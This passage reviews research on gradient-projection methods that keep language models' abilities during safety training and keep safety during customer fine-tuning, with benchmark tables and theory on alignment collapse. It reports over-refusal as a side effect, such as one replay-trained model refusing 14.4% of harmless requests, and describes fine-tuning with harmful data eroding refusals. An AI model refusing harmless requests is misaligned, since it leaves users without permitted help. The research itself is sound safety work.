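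Supervised training took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection and 2 hours 56 minutes with it. The reference examples added only 11% to the text processed, so most of the extra time probably went to handling and projecting the gradients. Sun and colleagues don't report memory use. For a model with seven billion parameters, storing the two directions at two bytes per number would take 28 gigabytes, which could be split across the eight GPUs in their cluster.

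### What the projection saved

Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Four safety benchmarks measured how well the models refused harmful prompts, including some written to get around their safety training. Six others covered factual recall, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following, helpful and honest behavior, and robustness to altered text. The table averages the published scores within each group:

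| Safety training | Qwen: safety | Qwen: ability | Llama: safety | Llama: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Supervised | 85.4 | 53.7 | 79.8 | 47.0 |
| Supervised, with projection | 83.1 | 55.7 | 80.1 | 48.7 |
| DPO | 72.6 | 55.3 | 72.9 | 40.4 |
| DPO, with projection | 78.9 | 56.5 | 73.8 | 49.2 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
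| Supervised, then DPO, with replay | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| Supervised, then DPO, with averaged weights | 77.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 48.2 |
| Supervised, then DPO, with projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

After both stages, projection reduced the alignment tax from 5.1 to 1.9 points on Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 on Llama. Average safety barely changed, but on Llama the refusal rate for toxic prompts from real conversations fell from 59.4% to 45.8%, and the score against jailbreaks from 99.9 to 94.5. Refusals of prompts about stereotypes rose from 72.6% to 88.1%, which offset these losses in the average. None of the four safety benchmarks measures whether the model also refuses harmless requests.

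The study's main figure is "average gain", the mean percentage change from the starting model over all ten benchmarks. After both stages, the average gain on Qwen was 42.7% with projection and 34.0% without it. About 7.5 points of that 8.8-point difference come from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall where accuracy was 3.0% with projection and 0.5% without it. Because the starting model scored only 3.3%, a difference of 2.5 percentage points is a very large relative change. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement, so the average gain over the other nine benchmarks was lower with projection than without it.

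Replay did much worse here than in most of the earlier comparisons. It mixed 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback with the 10,000 safety examples. The UltraFeedback examples were so much longer that they made up about 84% of the text in supervised training, which may have diluted the safety signal. The replay data also left out the truthfulness examples that the projection used. A fairer test would replay both reference sets and try several mixing ratios.

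### How much two directions can cover

The choice of reference data seemed to matter in DPO. On Qwen, SimpleQA accuracy fell from 3.3% to 1.6% without projection. Accuracy was 1.9% when the method protected only the helpfulness direction, 3.2% with only the truthfulness direction and 3.4% with both. Using as few as 50 examples per set also gave 3.4%.

Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that each direction protects a particular ability. Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 grade-school math problems during supervised training. SimpleQA accuracy was 3.4%, compared with 3.6% with the standard sets and 0.8% without projection, even though math problems contain few of the facts needed to answer SimpleQA questions. One possible explanation is that all three reference sets reward giving an answer, whereas the safety data mostly reward refusing. Without projection, the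 model may have been declining factual questions it could still answer, but the published scores do not separate refusals from wrong answers.

The first-order guarantee covers only the average losses on the reference examples, so it doesn't directly protect abilities that those examples leave out. After both stages of training, Qwen scored slightly lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with projection (70.6%) than without it (72.1%), and both scores were below the starting score of 73.5%. Sampling error in the reference gradients weakens the guarantee further.

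The directions also go out of date. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, DPO reduced SimpleQA accuracy to 1.5%, no better than without projection. On Qwen, GPM, which stores input directions instead of gradients, had an average ability score of 54.5, compared with 53.7 for plain supervised training and 55.7 for OGPSA.

### A larger sample in reinforcement learning

Protecting input directions worked better in reinforcement learning. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 examples of common sense, math and code through the starting model and recorded the inputs to its layers. They then restricted each weight update to directions in which those inputs had almost no component. As with GPM, the protected directions don't need to be recomputed, but they cover only inputs like those in the sample.

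Training used GRPO, which generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. A safety classifier supplied the rewards, and the projection replaced GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while the average over seven ability benchmarks rose from 58.9 to 59.1. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the success rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2% and average ability fell from 43.6 to 43.0.

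Compared with GRPO without the penalty, projection added 4.5% to the time per step on Llama and raised peak GPU memory from 68.7 to 72.1 gigabytes. The penalty made standard GRPO slower than both. Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples preserved ability better but made the model less safe. Niu and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the smaller space left for safety updates.

Both methods impose the "leave alone" condition. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) instead projects the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the gradient for reasoning tasks, as A-GEM would, which allows reasoning to improve. According to the paper, this projection can remove much of the safety gradient when the conflict is severe, so the method also tries to keep as much of it as possible.

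### When later fine-tuning wears away safety

The order of the tasks can also be reversed. Companies let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data, and the model may then start to comply with harmful requests. Safety is now the old task, and it is easier to represent because the company has its safety-training data.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on math, sentiment or coding tasks. A-GEM used a small memory of safety examples, equal to 5% of the new data. The replay method, DER, trained the model to reproduce its earlier outputs on the same number of stored examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded:

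| Fine-tuning method | Math, harmless data | Math, 10% harmful data | Sentiment, 10% harmful data | Coding, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

On harmless math data, A-GEM prevented almost all the damage to safety, and math accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 24.8% without protection. It protected safety much less well than replay when some of the new data taught the model to comply with harmful requests. DER can also restore safety after it has been damaged, which projection can't do. But after math training with 10% harmful data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 1.3% without protection.

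Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, combine the two approaches in a method called SafeGrad. It projects the customer's gradient when there is a conflict and then adds the full safety gradient:

d = g′_user + ρg_safe,

where g′_user is the customer's gradient after any projection and ρ is normally 1. The inner product of d with g_safe is at least ρ‖g_safe‖², so every small step lowers the safety loss unless its gradient is zero. That loss measures how far the model's answers to 100 safety prompts have moved from those of the original model. Lowering it can restore the original behavior, but the method does not aim for anything safer.

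Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 sentiment examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. The average share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts was 49.4% without protection, 22.8% when they mixed the safety examples into the customer's data, and 4.0% with SafeGrad. Sentiment accuracy was 94.3%, 94.2% and 93.7%, respectively. In a separate comparison, SafeGrad used 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as unprotected fine-tuning.

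It is unclear how much of this is due to the projection, because SafeGrad also gives safety far more weight than the mixed training does and uses a different safety loss. There is no comparison with SafeGrad without its projection step. With a more ordinary safety loss and 20% harmful data, SafeGrad's unsafe share was 11.7% instead of 4.4%. The measured conflict between the two gradients was also mild, with a cosine of −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.05, adding the two gradients would still lower the safety loss to first order unless the customer's gradient was more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient.

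With entirely harmless data, the cosine between the gradients was 0.02, so Yi and colleagues conclude that there is no conflict. But harmless math data badly damaged safety in experiments by Alssum and colleagues. A-GEM prevented this damage, and since it changes a step only when the gradients conflict, conflicts must have arisen during training, at least in that experiment. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) nevertheless finds that safety can collapse without harmless training examples that have unusually strong conflicts. It attributes the damage to changes in curvature, concentrated in the model's later layers.

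*SPARD* (2026) checks the safety loss itself, which can reveal damage that has built up over many steps. After an ordinary fine-tuning step, it does nothing if the loss is at or below a threshold τ. Otherwise it moves the parameters by

−((L_safe − τ)/‖g_safe‖²) g_safe,

which brings the loss back to τ to first order. This is closer to GEM's original condition on losses than to its condition on each step.

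### Can curvature defeat the projection?

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning can damage safety even if its first step is perpendicular to every direction that matters for safety. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, that both start at zero, with a fine-tuning loss of θ₁ + cθ₁θ₂ and a safety loss of ½λθ₂². The first fine-tuning gradient is (1, 0), so the first step does not affect safety. But as θ₁ falls, the gradient's second entry, cθ₁, becomes nonzero and pushes θ₂ away from zero. After a short training time t, θ₂ is about ct²/2, so the safety loss is about λc²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues prove that whenever curvature bends the training path in this way, the safety loss grows at least in proportion to t⁴ early in training.

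However, the theorem describes training without protection. In the example, removing the second entry of the gradient at every step would keep θ₂ at zero and prevent all the damage. Curvature makes a fixed projection fail only if the directions that matter for safety change during training. Springer and colleagues recognize this and say a projection must keep tracking those directions. Their experiments measure how much fine-tuning overlaps with safety-sensitive directions but do not test whether a projection fails.

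There may also be no separate set of safety directions to protect. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for one in five Llama and Qwen models by comparing their weights before and after safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on math data that included 20% harmful examples, and removed the main safety directions from the resulting weight changes. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced math accuracy, and did so faster than removing random directions. Because the experiment tested fixed directions taken from weight changes, it does not rule out methods that compare current gradients, but it makes a permanent safety projection that takes little compute less plausible.

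### Less damage or positive transfer?

The evidence mostly shows that projection reduces damage to general ability rather than improving it. In all six combinations of model and training method that Sun and colleagues tested, average ability with projection was below that of the starting model. A few individual scores rose, such as SimpleQA accuracy on Llama, which increased from 1.9% to between 2.9% and 3.3%, but replay also raised it, to between 2.6% and 4.1%.

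Qwen's score for helpful, honest and harmless behavior was 88.8 before training. After supervised training with projection, it was 90.0 in the main comparison but 87.1 in a later test with the same settings. Sun and colleagues report no error bars, so small gains like the one in the main comparison are weak evidence of positive backward transfer.

Niu and colleagues report the spread over three runs. Qwen's largest gain was on OlympiadBench, a set of competition math problems, where accuracy rose from 37.8% to 39.0%, well beyond that spread. But a method without projection reached 39.7% on the same test, so the gain does not show that projection improves old abilities.

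For the reverse problem of preserving safety during fine-tuning, Alssum et al. and Yi et al. mainly compare protected with unprotected fine-tuning. They show that projection, alone or with replay, can prevent much of the loss of safety. Positive backward transfer would require the fine-tuned model to be safer than it was before fine-tuning, without simply refusing more harmless requests.
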